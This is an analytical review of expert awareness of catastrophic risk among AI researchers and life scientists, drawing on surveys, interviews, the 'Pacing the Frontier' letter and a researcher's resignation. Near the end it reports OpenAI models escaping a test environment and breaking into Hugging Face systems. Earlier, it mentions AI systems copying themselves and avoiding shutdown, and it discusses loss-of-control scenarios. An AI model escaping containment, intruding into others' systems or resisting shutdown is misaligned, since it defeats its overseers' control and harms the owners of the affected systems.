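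The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller project on AI alone. It brought together 11 people who were concerned about existential risk and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read background material, debated online and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the typical concerned participant.

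The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small convergence came from debate. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

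Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain why they still differed by a factor of more than 150. They started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group noted that the arrival of humans had often led to the extinction of less intelligent species, and thought humanity would be in similar danger from far more capable AI.

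### Is the problem a lack of information?

In the study of science communication, the "deficit model" is the assumption that people disagree with experts because they lack information. If it is true, the way to reduce disagreement is to explain things better. Field comes close to this view in suggesting that scepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

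Many of the survey's respondents disagreed with the premises. Among those who knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, 29% still thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the other respondents. The institute's debates are even harder to reconcile with the deficit model, because the participants had information, time and an incentive to engage, yet hardly changed their views.

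But the participants in those debates had agreed to spend weeks or months on the subject, so the results don't show how a computer-vision researcher who has never heard a serious argument about extinction would react. The Harvard newcomers are the closest test of hearing the arguments for the first time, and their estimates did rise.

A third of the experts in Field's survey had at most heard of the alignment problem. If a talk raised that group's estimates of the risk by 12 percentage points, as the Harvard event did for people with a little familiarity, the average across all the experts would rise by 4 points. The actual rise would probably be smaller, since the Harvard audience chose to attend and may have been unusually open to persuasion. A 4-point rise would be worthwhile to anyone who thinks researchers underestimate the risk, but most of the disagreement would remain.

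The deficit model also assumes that the experts know the answer. A doctor who tells a worried patient about a vaccine can describe trials in which thousands of people took it. Nobody has comparable results about human extinction, so a course on existential risk would have to teach an argument whose conclusion is disputed. A fair course would include the objections, and some researchers might become less concerned after hearing them. At Harvard, where Kestin put objections to the speaker, two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, although ten people are too few to show a trend.

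Theoretical arguments seldom persuaded the sceptics in the 2023 project, but they expected to become more worried if independent evaluators found that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. They already knew what AI safety researchers feared, and were waiting for evidence that it was starting to happen. Both groups also expected to learn a lot from whether people they respected changed their minds.

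## Life scientists' awareness of catastrophic misuse and accidents

Social scientists began asking biologists about the dangers of their work in the early 2000s, more than a decade before AI Impacts first surveyed AI researchers. Most of their studies concern dual-use research, which is meant to do good but could also be used to cause harm. In 2001, for example, Australian scientists reported an experiment aimed at controlling mice by making them infertile. They added a gene for an immune-system protein to the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed even vaccinated mice. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, recounts the resulting worry that the same technique might make smallpox deadlier. Other studies cover the broader category of biorisk, the risk of harm from biological research through accident, theft or misuse.

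Biology has the longest record of such studies because governments took an interest early. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and its members have repeatedly called for science courses to cover it. Interest grew after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001. Rappert, Chevrier and Dando recount in *In-Depth Implementation of the BTWC* that the treaty's members devoted their 2005 meetings to codes of conduct for scientists. A code would achieve little if scientists did not know what it was for, so it made sense to study how much they knew.

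The questions in nearly all the studies are about misuse or accidents in general, which could mean anything from one infected technician to a pandemic. None of the main studies included a question about human extinction. Biologists who have never thought about misuse have probably not considered that an engineered disease could end humanity, so low awareness of misuse suggests low awareness of existential risk. High awareness of misuse is much weaker evidence about existential risk awareness, because a virologist may think every week about a theft from her freezer without thinking about extinction.

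### Early seminars and surveys

Malcolm Dando and Brian Rappert, two British social scientists, interviewed some of the country's biologists in 2002 and 2003 and found little awareness of dual-use issues. They decided against a questionnaire because many people might misunderstand the questions or feel accused. Instead, they held 25 seminars, all but one at British universities (Dando and Rappert, 2005, *Codes of Conduct for the Life Sciences*). They described the mousepox experiment and asked whether the scientists should have done it and whether a journal should have published it. Most seminars were part of a department's weekly series, so the audience probably included people who would have ignored a survey about biological weapons.

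Few participants had thought much about these issues. Many considered the questions pointless because, if one laboratory refused to do an experiment, another would do it, and then every expert would know the result. Dando and Rappert raised an extreme example, the effort to recreate the 1918 Spanish flu virus, but dropped it when participants gave the same answer. In slides published by WFCC, a world federation of microbe collections, Dando later reported little evidence that participants saw biological weapons as a substantial threat.

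The pair and their colleagues later held more than 100 seminars in countries including the United States, South Africa, Japan, Uganda and Ukraine, according to the University of Exeter's *The Life Sciences, Biosecurity, and Dual Use Research*. After the first seminars outside Britain, Rappert and colleagues reported that life scientists in Europe, South Africa and the United States were generally unaware of what the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits. Similar discussions went the same way in many places, which is good evidence that ignorance was common. But the organisers judged awareness from what people said, without counting how many knew what, so "generally unaware" could mean 60% of participants or 95%.

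The National Academies' *Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* describes a 2007 American survey. The organisers emailed 10,000 life scientists who belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and about 20% answered at least some of the questions. Among those doing research at the time, 16% thought their work had dual-use potential. Of 1,744 respondents, 260 (15%) had changed how they worked because they feared their research might help bioterrorists. The most common change was to say less about their research in conversation (9%), and 4% had decided against a particular project or experiment.

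This finding surprised most of the committee that ran the survey. At a biosecurity forum in Budapest, the organisers asked 59 attendees to guess how many American life scientists had taken such steps, and 43 guessed fewer than ten. People who work on a risk can evidently underestimate how many other scientists act on it.

The 15% may still be too high. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with "select agents", the dangerous microbes and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly, although the committee estimated that fewer than 10% of American life scientists could legally do so. Some respondents may have misread the question or done the work before the rules took effect, but people with such experience may also have been more willing to answer. Respondents with this experience were about twice as likely as others to have changed their behaviour (24% against 11%). If only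 10% of scientists had it, the share who had made a change would be about 12%, so this kind of self-selection would make little difference. Other kinds might matter more, and the National Academies warn against applying the results to all American life scientists. If we assume nothing about those who did not answer, the share of the 10,000 who had made a change could be anywhere from 3% to 85%.

Universities were teaching little about misuse at the time. The National Research Council's *Challenges and Opportunities for Education About Dual Use Issues in the Life Sciences* (2011) summarises a review of 142 life science degree courses at 57 European universities. Three offered a module on biosecurity (protection against theft and deliberate misuse), and another 36 at least mentioned it, while 68 modules covered bioethics. A similar review of 197 courses in Japan found three biosecurity modules.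 The reviewers relied mainly on course descriptions posted online, so they will have missed discussions of misuse that the descriptions left out.

### Awareness depends on the kind of research

A Swiss project suggests that averages for all biologists hide large differences in awareness between fields. The Swiss Academy of Sciences invited life scientists from a wide range of fields to discuss misuse, and 46 took part. Oeschger and Jenal (2018) report in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* that those who worked with harmful agents such as flu viruses were the most aware, along with some synthetic biologists, who design and build new biological systems. They said they already considered biosecurity when planning experiments and often discussed it with colleagues. Participants from other fields thought awareness was low among their peers and students, and even among managers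 and biosafety officers. Graduate students said their university courses had not covered misuse.

The evidence for high awareness is better than the evidence for low awareness, because the pathogen researchers described their own habits, while those who reported low awareness were partly guessing about scientists who were not there. Their guess that absent scientists are less aware is plausible, though, because scientists who accept an invitation to discuss misuse are probably more interested in it than most.

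People who handle dangerous microbes think about the danger, but risky results can also come from other fields. The mousepox result came from pest control research, and Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) point out in *Unmet Expectations* that studies of the immune system and computer models of viruses can also have dual-use potential. An immunologist who has never worked with a dangerous pathogen may have less reason to notice when a result could help someone make one.

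Most of the Swiss participants, including some who knew the subject well, thought deliberate misuse very unlikely. They pointed out that there had been only one large-scale case of research-related misuse, the anthrax letters, and that terrorists could find natural pathogens without the latest biotechnology. Some worried, however, that hostile governments might use published research in secret weapons programmes.

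The American respondents in 2007 sounded more worried. On average, they estimated a 51% chance of an act of bioterrorism somewhere in the world within five years, and a 28% chance that dual-use research would help someone carry one out. But the anthrax letters were still recent, and an "act of bioterrorism" need not be a catastrophe. The term would also cover a 1984 attack in Oregon, in which a religious group contaminated salad bars with salmonella and made about 750 people ill.

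Although the Swiss scientists thought the risk was low, almost all wanted more discussion and education. Most doubted the value of a code of conduct, however, so the academy, which had hoped to write one, published a brochure instead. Only one of the more than 30 institutes represented had its own guidelines on responsible behaviour.

### Feeling responsible and acting on it

Greene and colleagues provide the best recent evidence about practice. In early 2022 they emailed 347 people in life science departments at a leading American research university, and 183 (53%) responded. After they removed people who rushed or failed attention checks, their sample was 127 researchers who manipulate DNA or RNA in living organisms, cells or viruses. Most were postdoctoral researchers and graduate students.

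Under official guidance, including the World Health Organization's, life scientists should practise a "culture of responsibility", which means following safety rules when nobody is watching and acting on dangers that no rule yet covers. Such a broad ideal is hard to score anyone against, so Greene and colleagues compared respondents with their own standards. They asked each respondent how often a typical scientist in their research community should consider a risk, and how often they considered it in their own laboratory. Someone who thought colleagues should consider accidents every month, but did so only once a year, fell short.

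To keep the survey brief, the team asked each person about only one kind of risk:

| Risk | Faculty who met their own standard | Others who met their own standard | Felt unofficially responsible for considering it | Had formal training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accidents | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 | 71% | 70% |
| Deliberate misuse of biological material | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 | 82% | 13% |
| Release of information that others could misuse | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 | 93% | 7% |

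Of the 84 people who answered both questions, 17 considered the risk as often as they thought a typical colleague should. The gap was widest for deliberate misuse, where most people felt responsible but only two of 31 met this standard. The most common answer among non-faculty was that they never or almost never considered misuse or the release of dangerous information. Most said these subjects never or almost never came up at lab meetings.

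The groups are tiny, so one professor more or less would change a faculty figure by about 15 percentage points. The result for junior researchers and misuse is much firmer. If most junior researchers at the university met their own standard, a sample in which only one of 24 did would be very unlikely. Greene and colleagues argue that people who ignored the survey were probably busier or less interested, and so no better at considering risks. This is plausible, but nobody has checked it, and other universities may differ.

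Part of the gap may also be harmless. Respondents could easily say that other people should think about safety every month, so they may have set a standard they did not hold. Most worked with fairly low-risk organisms, and 71 of 91 said their laboratory could do little or no harm even if they were careless. A researcher who studies baker's yeast may be right not to think about theft often. Greene and colleagues argue that some of these respondents may underestimate the danger, since hardly any had training in misuse or the release of information.

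Training may help, but it would not remove the other obstacles. Most respondents thought career pressures discouraged scientists from considering risks, and only seven thought they encouraged it. Researchers also thought it would be fairly easy to deal with dangerous information while designing a study, but harder when writing it up, by which time they might have spent years on the work and need the publication. A course that reached them at the design stage would therefore be more likely to change what they did.

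### What teaching has achieved

Supporters of biosecurity education have often documented scientists' lack of knowledge but have seldom measured how much scientists learn from being taught. *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion* (Millett, Dando and Shang, 2024) still describes the efforts as fragmented after two decades of seminars and courses, with wide differences in focus, format and content. Dando and Rappert received many positive comments about their seminars, which suggests that people enjoyed them but does not show whether anyone later worked differently.

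Some of the few measured results come from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer living things. *The Dual-Use Education Gap* describes a 2018 survey of 192 people from 74 universities in 29 countries. The researchers used the survey to design a workshop on dual-use research for iGEM teams, and concluded from both that existing teaching had failed to cover the subject.

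iGEM began its own workshops on dual-use research in 2021. Flores-Coronado, Alanis-Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research*, report that 15 teams identified dual-use risks in their own projects that year. One did so after attending an iGEM workshop, and three others had been to similar workshops run by local associations.

These figures cannot show whether the workshops helped, because they leave out the teams that attended one and reported no risks. Suppose 300 teams competed. If 20 had attended a workshop, 20% of them would have reported a risk, compared with 4% of the rest. If 100 had attended, the figures would be 4% and 5.5%, and there would be no sign that the workshops helped. Even in the first case, teams that already cared about misuse might have been more likely to sign up.

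A better test would be to assign laboratories to training at random and ask Greene and colleagues' questions before the training and a year later. This is feasible, since other researchers have already run a randomised trial of research ethics discussions inside laboratories. Greene and colleagues suggest an even simpler test: tell scientists at an institution that most of their colleagues share their sense of responsibility, and see whether they then consider risks more often.

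### What calls for education leave out

Some critics think the courses would teach the wrong lesson. Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos spent years attending meetings about synthetic biology and biological weapons. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (2014), they accept that education is worthwhile as part of a larger strategy, but object that it usually relies on a simple story in which a well-meaning scientist publishes a dangerous result and a terrorist follows it like a recipe.

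The story leaves out tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists acquire by working alongside others and cannot fully write down. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to make biological weapons and failed, and studies of such groups emphasise how hard the practical work was. The story also leaves out organisation. Weapons programmes in the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq needed different teams for research, production and testing, and had trouble getting them to work together. An experiment is also hard to label as safe or dangerous in isolation, because the same work may be vaccine research in one place and weapons development in another.

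Marris and colleagues add that the story casts suspicion on outsiders, especially amateur biologists. Yet American investigators attributed the anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, a professional scientist in a US defence laboratory. People who discuss misuse also rarely mention that military agencies fund a lot of synthetic biology.

If these critics are right, some scientists classed as unaware in surveys may have judged correctly that nobody could turn their papers into weapons. Teaching them the simple story would repeat the mistake of the deficit model. It could also discourage them from helping with biosecurity. Marris and colleagues cite interviews in which British scientists were much more willing to help when treated as "guardians" than as "naive dupes".

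The criticism applies most to courses that warn scientists about amateurs misusing published research, and less to awareness in general. Tacit knowledge is much less of an obstacle for trained scientists or governments, and if the likeliest culprit is someone like Ivins, colleagues in the same building are best placed to notice. Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm, and Marris and colleagues themselves complain that talk of terrorism distracts from them. A good course could cover all of this, including why weapons are hard to make.

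The practical barriers may also fall. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) describes AI models trained on biological data that increasingly predict results scientists once had to obtain by trial and error, including how mutations affect viruses that could cause pandemics. These predictions would save a skilled team a lot of time, but someone would still have to make and grow the virus.

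### Why so few experiments are flagged as dangerous

People who check biology research for danger find almost none, though they should find plenty if the field is full of dangerous work that scientists fail to notice. Rappert reports that the Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 biology manuscripts between 2005 and 2008, identified 28 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none for that reason. Between 2009 and early 2014, the Wellcome Trust, a large British research funder, flagged two grant applications and turned both down on scientific grounds. Meanwhile, the US government was spending billions of dollars more on research into defences against biological attack, the kind of work most likely to raise concerns.

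The simplest explanation is that very little research is dangerous. If so, most biologists have no urgent need to learn about misuse, and the argument for raising awareness in their field is weak.

The people checking may also be unable to recognise the danger, or may not really be looking. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 randomly chosen life science journals. Of the 155 that responded, only about 12 had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had handled such manuscripts without having heard the term "dual use". Flores-Coronado and colleagues cite a study of 216 Latin American journals that found no such policies. Scientists can also miss the potential for misuse in their own work. In the 2007 American survey, 82 people said their current research fell into categories that government advisers had singled out for special review, such as making a microbe more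 transmissible, but 30% of them did not consider it dual-use. Some may have disagreed with the categories. Rappert notes that better-educated scientists might, in theory, flag more.

Scientists may also abandon dangerous work before an editor sees it. In the 2007 survey, 4% of respondents had decided against a project or experiment because of fears about misuse, while 1% had decided against submitting a manuscript. Editors also usually weigh harm against benefit. The journals that published the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu virus and its reconstruction decided that the benefits outweighed the risks, so a lack of rejections does not show that the submitted work was safe.

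To choose between these explanations, independent experts could re-examine a random sample of papers that nobody flagged, but they might not agree. Greene and colleagues mention a study in which experts differed widely over how much synthetic biology has dual-use potential. The low numbers are therefore poor evidence for or against scientists' awareness.

The best-known exception to life scientists' generally limited engagement with biosecurity came in 2011, when two teams submitted papers on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. US government advisers at first recommended leaving out some details, and 40 flu researchers began a moratorium on such experiments that lasted a year. *Microorganisms*, a 2016 article on biosecurity, treats the continuing debate about these experiments as an exception.

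### Biologists and AI

No broad survey of biologists about AI-assisted biology or engineered pandemics seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest study, Walsh and Gronvall's *Virologist Opinions* (2025), draws on interviews from mid-2024. They approached 84 people, most of whom had written papers on virology policy, and analysed 20 interviews, 19 of them with academic virologists.

The virologists expected both the benefits and the risks of AI to come mainly in the future. Many doubted that AI could design a worse pathogen than nature produces, or that an attacker would need AI when natural pathogens are already deadly. Almost none wanted to ban any kind of computer-based experiment. Very few knew much about current policy debates on AI and biology, and most were unfamiliar with the tests developers use to check whether an AI model could help someone cause harm. Other virologists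 probably knew even less, since the researchers had chosen people interested in virology policy.

Scientists who build AI tools for biology and chemistry can also overlook the danger of misuse. Flores-Coronado and colleagues quote a drug-discovery team whose AI models generated possible chemical weapons. The team had been "vaguely aware" of concerns about pathogens and toxic chemicals but thought these had nothing to do with people who worked on computers. "The thought had never struck us," they wrote of the possibility that others might misuse their models, even though they had worked on Ebola and nerve toxins. Once they saw the risk, they restricted access to the details of their model.

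Unlike the drug-discovery team, which had not considered the question, the virologists had reasons for their doubts. Several had seen chatbots give wrong answers. But the virologists were judging the AI systems of 2024, and many expected their opinions to change as the tools improved.

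## Interviews, public statements and publications by AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers rarely record the reasoning behind an answer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on longer interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about the automation of AI research. Of the 25, 20 named this automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. An AI system that could do the work of AI developers could help build a better system, which could then help build a better one still. Some researchers expect this loop to speed up until it no longer needs people, a scenario they call an intelligence explosion.

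### What the 25 researchers said

The team invited 182 people, and 25 (14%) agreed to an interview of 40 to 60 minutes. Seven worked at frontier AI companies (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic), and four had left such companies. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

Seven participants had written papers that the team found by searching for terms such as "intelligence explosion". Eight came from conference workshops on related subjects, and ten from personal contacts and referrals. The team asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, which probably made the group more varied. But people who publish on intelligence explosions have already heard of the idea, so the interviews cannot show how many AI researchers have heard of it.

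The figure of 20 also depends on the interview format. Participants spent most of the interview discussing automated AI research before the interviewer asked how it compared with other AI risks, so it was already on their minds. University College London's survey asked AI researchers for their greatest worry without suggesting any, and got very different answers. The team also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants' positions for the paper's charts, and one researcher identified the themes alone. Nobody checked how often a second person would have sorted the answers the same way.

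In 18 interviews, participants said that automated research would make other AI risks worse. If AI developers would normally need four years to get from a model that can explain a virus to one that can design a deadlier one, and automation cut that to six months, governments would have much less time to prepare. In 17 interviews, participants feared that AI would improve faster than institutions could adapt or people could understand it. Six participants worried that whoever automated research first would gain too much power, and six worried that people would lose their jobs or become irrelevant.

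None of the prepared questions mentioned extinction, and a researcher could give most of these reasons without expecting extinction. But one participant feared that whoever first automated AI research would permanently control the future of AI. That could be an existential catastrophe, depending on what they did with that control.

Many participants worried about automated research but doubted that it would lead to explosive growth. Of the 25 interviewed, 20 ranked automated research among the worst risks and 16 gave technical reasons to be sceptical of explosive growth, such as limited computing power, so at least 11 did both. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself.

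### How company and university researchers differed

All seven researchers at frontier companies said they regularly discussed these scenarios at work. One said the company's leaders raised the subject and encouraged staff to think about it. The academics had often given the subject little thought, and a doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

Some academics may keep quiet for professional reasons. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised such ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics feared losing funding. A professor said that in academia, people who don't criticise an idea look as if they don't know enough about it. If these accounts are typical, academics' public silence is poor evidence of what they believe.

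Participants gave three explanations for the difference. A former company researcher thought that people inside the companies had seen AI overcome one supposed limit after another and so no longer trusted predictions that it would stall. Others pointed out that academics who strongly believe in rapid progress often leave to join these companies. Sceptics added that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they need to impress investors.

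These explanations matter for the awareness argument. If working at a company makes researchers more concerned, seeing the same evidence might make academics more concerned too, but if companies instead attract researchers who are already concerned, that evidence might change little. Comparing seven company researchers with nine academics can't settle which explanation is right, and there were exceptions in both groups. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work, while one company researcher expected gradual change that everyone could observe.

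Academics may soon find it harder to judge for themselves what AI can do. Of the 20 participants with a clear opinion, half expected companies to restrict AI systems that can do AI research to internal use (the paper's summary gives 17 of 25). Academics who can test only public models could then underestimate the technology.

Views may also vary by region. A professor from China said that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies cared more about making money from applications. Several participants described similar scepticism in Europe. Field and colleagues call this evidence limited, since it rests on a few people's impressions of their peers.

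### From the 2023 extinction statement to "Pacing the Frontier"

The best-known public statement on the subject is a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The hundreds of signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement named extinction, signing it was fairly clear evidence that someone thought the risk deserved attention. But it gave no probability and proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

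*Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, contains a specific request but does not mention extinction. The signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies, ask the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

They give three reasons. Leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI advance too fast for people to understand or control. Society may therefore need a way to buy time. No company or country wants to slow down alone, and the tools to slow down together do not yet exist.

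The signatories want governments to be able to slow AI down, even if they never do, and are not asking anyone to pause or slow down now. Their concern about losing control could include existential catastrophe, as defined earlier, if the loss were permanent. But it could also include a few months in which a company did not understand what its models were doing.

The personal comments show how much the signatories disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must slow down together "to survive", and Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was making "catastrophic or existential risks" more likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Francesca Surraco, also of Anthropic, listed risks to safety, jobs, democracy and the environment. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points to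 Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought that deliberately pacing AI could do more harm than good but still signed, preferring a planned attempt to one made in panic.

A count of signatures does not distinguish between these people. It is good evidence that many people inside the companies know the argument about losing control of AI and want governments to prepare, but it does not show how many of them think AI could cause extinction.

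### What share of company staff signed?

The official page gives 1,171 signatories, and the number later rose to 1,324, according to the programmer Simon Willison. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list on the first day, when it had 1,134 names:

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
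| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The available headcounts cover all employees, so they don't show what share of technical staff signed. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) gives nearly 200,000 employees for Google's parent company, Alphabet, and an estimate of fewer than 10,000 for OpenAI. On those figures, about 0.1% of Alphabet's staff and at least 3% of OpenAI's signed on the first day.

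The Alphabet figure means little, because most of its employees do not help build advanced AI models. The OpenAI figure is more useful, but the share of its technical staff who signed could be several times higher. If 300 of the 330 signatories were technical, they would be 15% of a technical staff of 2,000 or 6% of a technical staff of 5,000. The list includes non-technical employees, such as a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta.

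Even the exact share of employees who signed would not show what the rest thought. They may have disagreed, missed the announcement, wanted a stronger demand or feared for their careers. Fear was probably not the main reason, since people could sign anonymously and 267 did. But an employer's attitude may affect how many employees sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

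*Pacing the Frontier* can be roughly compared with a February 2026 letter in which employees called for limits on military uses of AI. An early count of that letter found just over 160 signatories from Google and just over 40 from OpenAI. On its first day, *Pacing the Frontier* had only slightly more signatories from Google but about eight times as many from OpenAI. OpenAI's staff may have cared much more about the pace of AI than about its military uses, but it is also easier to sign a statement that one's employer helped to write.

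### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work might kill everyone before the decade ends. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak moderately in public but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

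*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such technology, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. Because he gave up his job over the risk, he provides clearer evidence than most researchers of acting on his concern.

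Two colleagues supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads the company's research on scalable oversight, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, and that more senior employees were generally more worried.

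Marks is in a good position to hear what colleagues think, but he gave an impression rather than a count. If he is right, senior staff may worry more because they know more about unreleased models. They may also have joined early because they already took the risk seriously.

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, but gave no figure (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without better alignment, and says most people could then die (Axios, 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*).

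The many percentages that newspapers printed that week were hard to compare, as these examples from Axios, Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and the newsletter Interconnects show:

| Person | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans within ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | Human extinction from AI | 10% to 20% |
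| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | "Doom" | 99.99% |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "Doom" | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust |
| Nathan Lambert, author of Interconnects | Complete extinction | Too low to be worth discussing |

Only Hubinger's estimate has both a clear outcome and a deadline. "Doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, so Amodei's 25% and Hubinger's 10% might express the same opinion. Hinton said that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". Newspapers also tend to quote people with striking opinions, so the list cannot show what a typical researcher thinks.

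### Were the warnings marketing?

Some critics suspected Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would hold back smaller rivals. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

Financial interest is a weak explanation of Coxon's behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that he left after about four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of the company. Financial interest is harder to rule out for people who still worked there, although telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future products would probably discourage them from buying shares.

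The 2025 interviews are better evidence, because the participants spoke a year before the controversy and were anonymous, so they could gain little publicity for their employers. Company researchers described regular internal discussions of AI that improves itself. This supports Coxon's claim that people in the companies take the danger seriously, but not his broader suggestion that they generally think AI could kill everyone this decade.

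Lambert, who disagrees with Coxon about extinction, also thinks Coxon was sincere. He writes that many employees of frontier companies hold similar views, but is unsure whether they are a majority. This is only his impression, but he has no reason to exaggerate support for a view he rejects.

### Researchers who disputed the warnings

Lambert mainly disputes the claim that automated research will lead to runaway progress. He accepts that AI will greatly speed up some tasks, especially mathematics and programming, where it already outperforms people. But he thinks models remain weak at intuition and creativity, and that people will still have to decide how an organisation uses its computers and staff. If those decisions take as long as before, faster programming will bring smaller gains than the companies expect.

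He admits that many company researchers predicted AI's progress better than he did, but argues that this does not make them right about what comes next. He also thinks that working among people who treat AI with "a religious energy" distorts their judgement. Working in a university could distort sceptics' judgement too, since the interviews suggest that colleagues there may mock anyone who takes the danger seriously.

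In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport makes a more specific objection. He describes today's AI agents as ordinary programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next action and then carry it out. He does not believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own, because language models' abilities are too limited and uneven. He says many computer scientists without formal ties to Silicon Valley agree, but offers no figures.

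Neither critic thinks AI is safe. Lambert worries about attacks on critical infrastructure and about biological risks. Newport wants companies to stop developing agents that run for days without supervision and have access to hacking tools. Both would count as concerned in a survey about catastrophic risk but not in one about extinction.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, an AI company. Coxon said that such incidents had helped persuade him to speak out. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, who thinks the incidents have generally been "security incidents" and sees better security practices as the more attainable place to start. Dinaburg declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much harder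 than his own work. He and Coxon may disagree less than it seems, since Dinaburg was talking about the incidents so far and Coxon about what more capable systems might do.

### How many AI papers are about safety?

Publications show what researchers spend time on, so they reflect practice more closely than signatures or interviews do. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) that safety made up about 2% of AI papers and that the annual number of safety papers grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022.

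The total number of AI papers also rose quickly, so that growth does not mean researchers became four times as interested in safety. If a field publishes 100 safety papers out of 10,000 one year and 400 out of 20,000 a few years later, safety papers have quadrupled but their share has only doubled, from 1% to 2%. The count ends before ChatGPT had much effect on what researchers published, so the current share could be quite different.

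The result depends heavily on what counts as safety. The Observatory used software to classify papers by their titles and abstracts, which let it cover far more papers than people could read. But with such a broad definition of safety, the software will include work that has little to do with extinction, such as stopping altered road signs from fooling a driverless car or explaining why a model rejected a loan application. It may also miss a paper whose abstract never mentions safety but whose method later helps people control more capable systems.

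In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed papers, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh found that much AI safety research dealt with practical problems in existing kinds of AI, such as making models reliable and understandable. If papers mainly about existential risk are a minority of safety papers, they must make up well below 2% of all AI papers. If they were a tenth of safety papers, for example, they would make up 0.2% of all AI papers.

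A low share of publications on existential risk would be weak evidence that researchers are unconcerned. A doctoral student usually works on what a supervisor's grant pays for, and it is hard to run an experiment on a system that does not exist yet. Frontier companies may also keep some of their safety research private. Funding can also inflate the count, because a researcher with no fear of extinction might take up alignment when a foundation offers money for it.

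### Is concern concentrated in frontier companies?

Belief in the risk extends beyond these companies. AI Impacts' 2023 survey found it among conference authors wherever they worked. The November 2026 survey on slowing AI development also suggests wider unease, although its result may depend on who took part.

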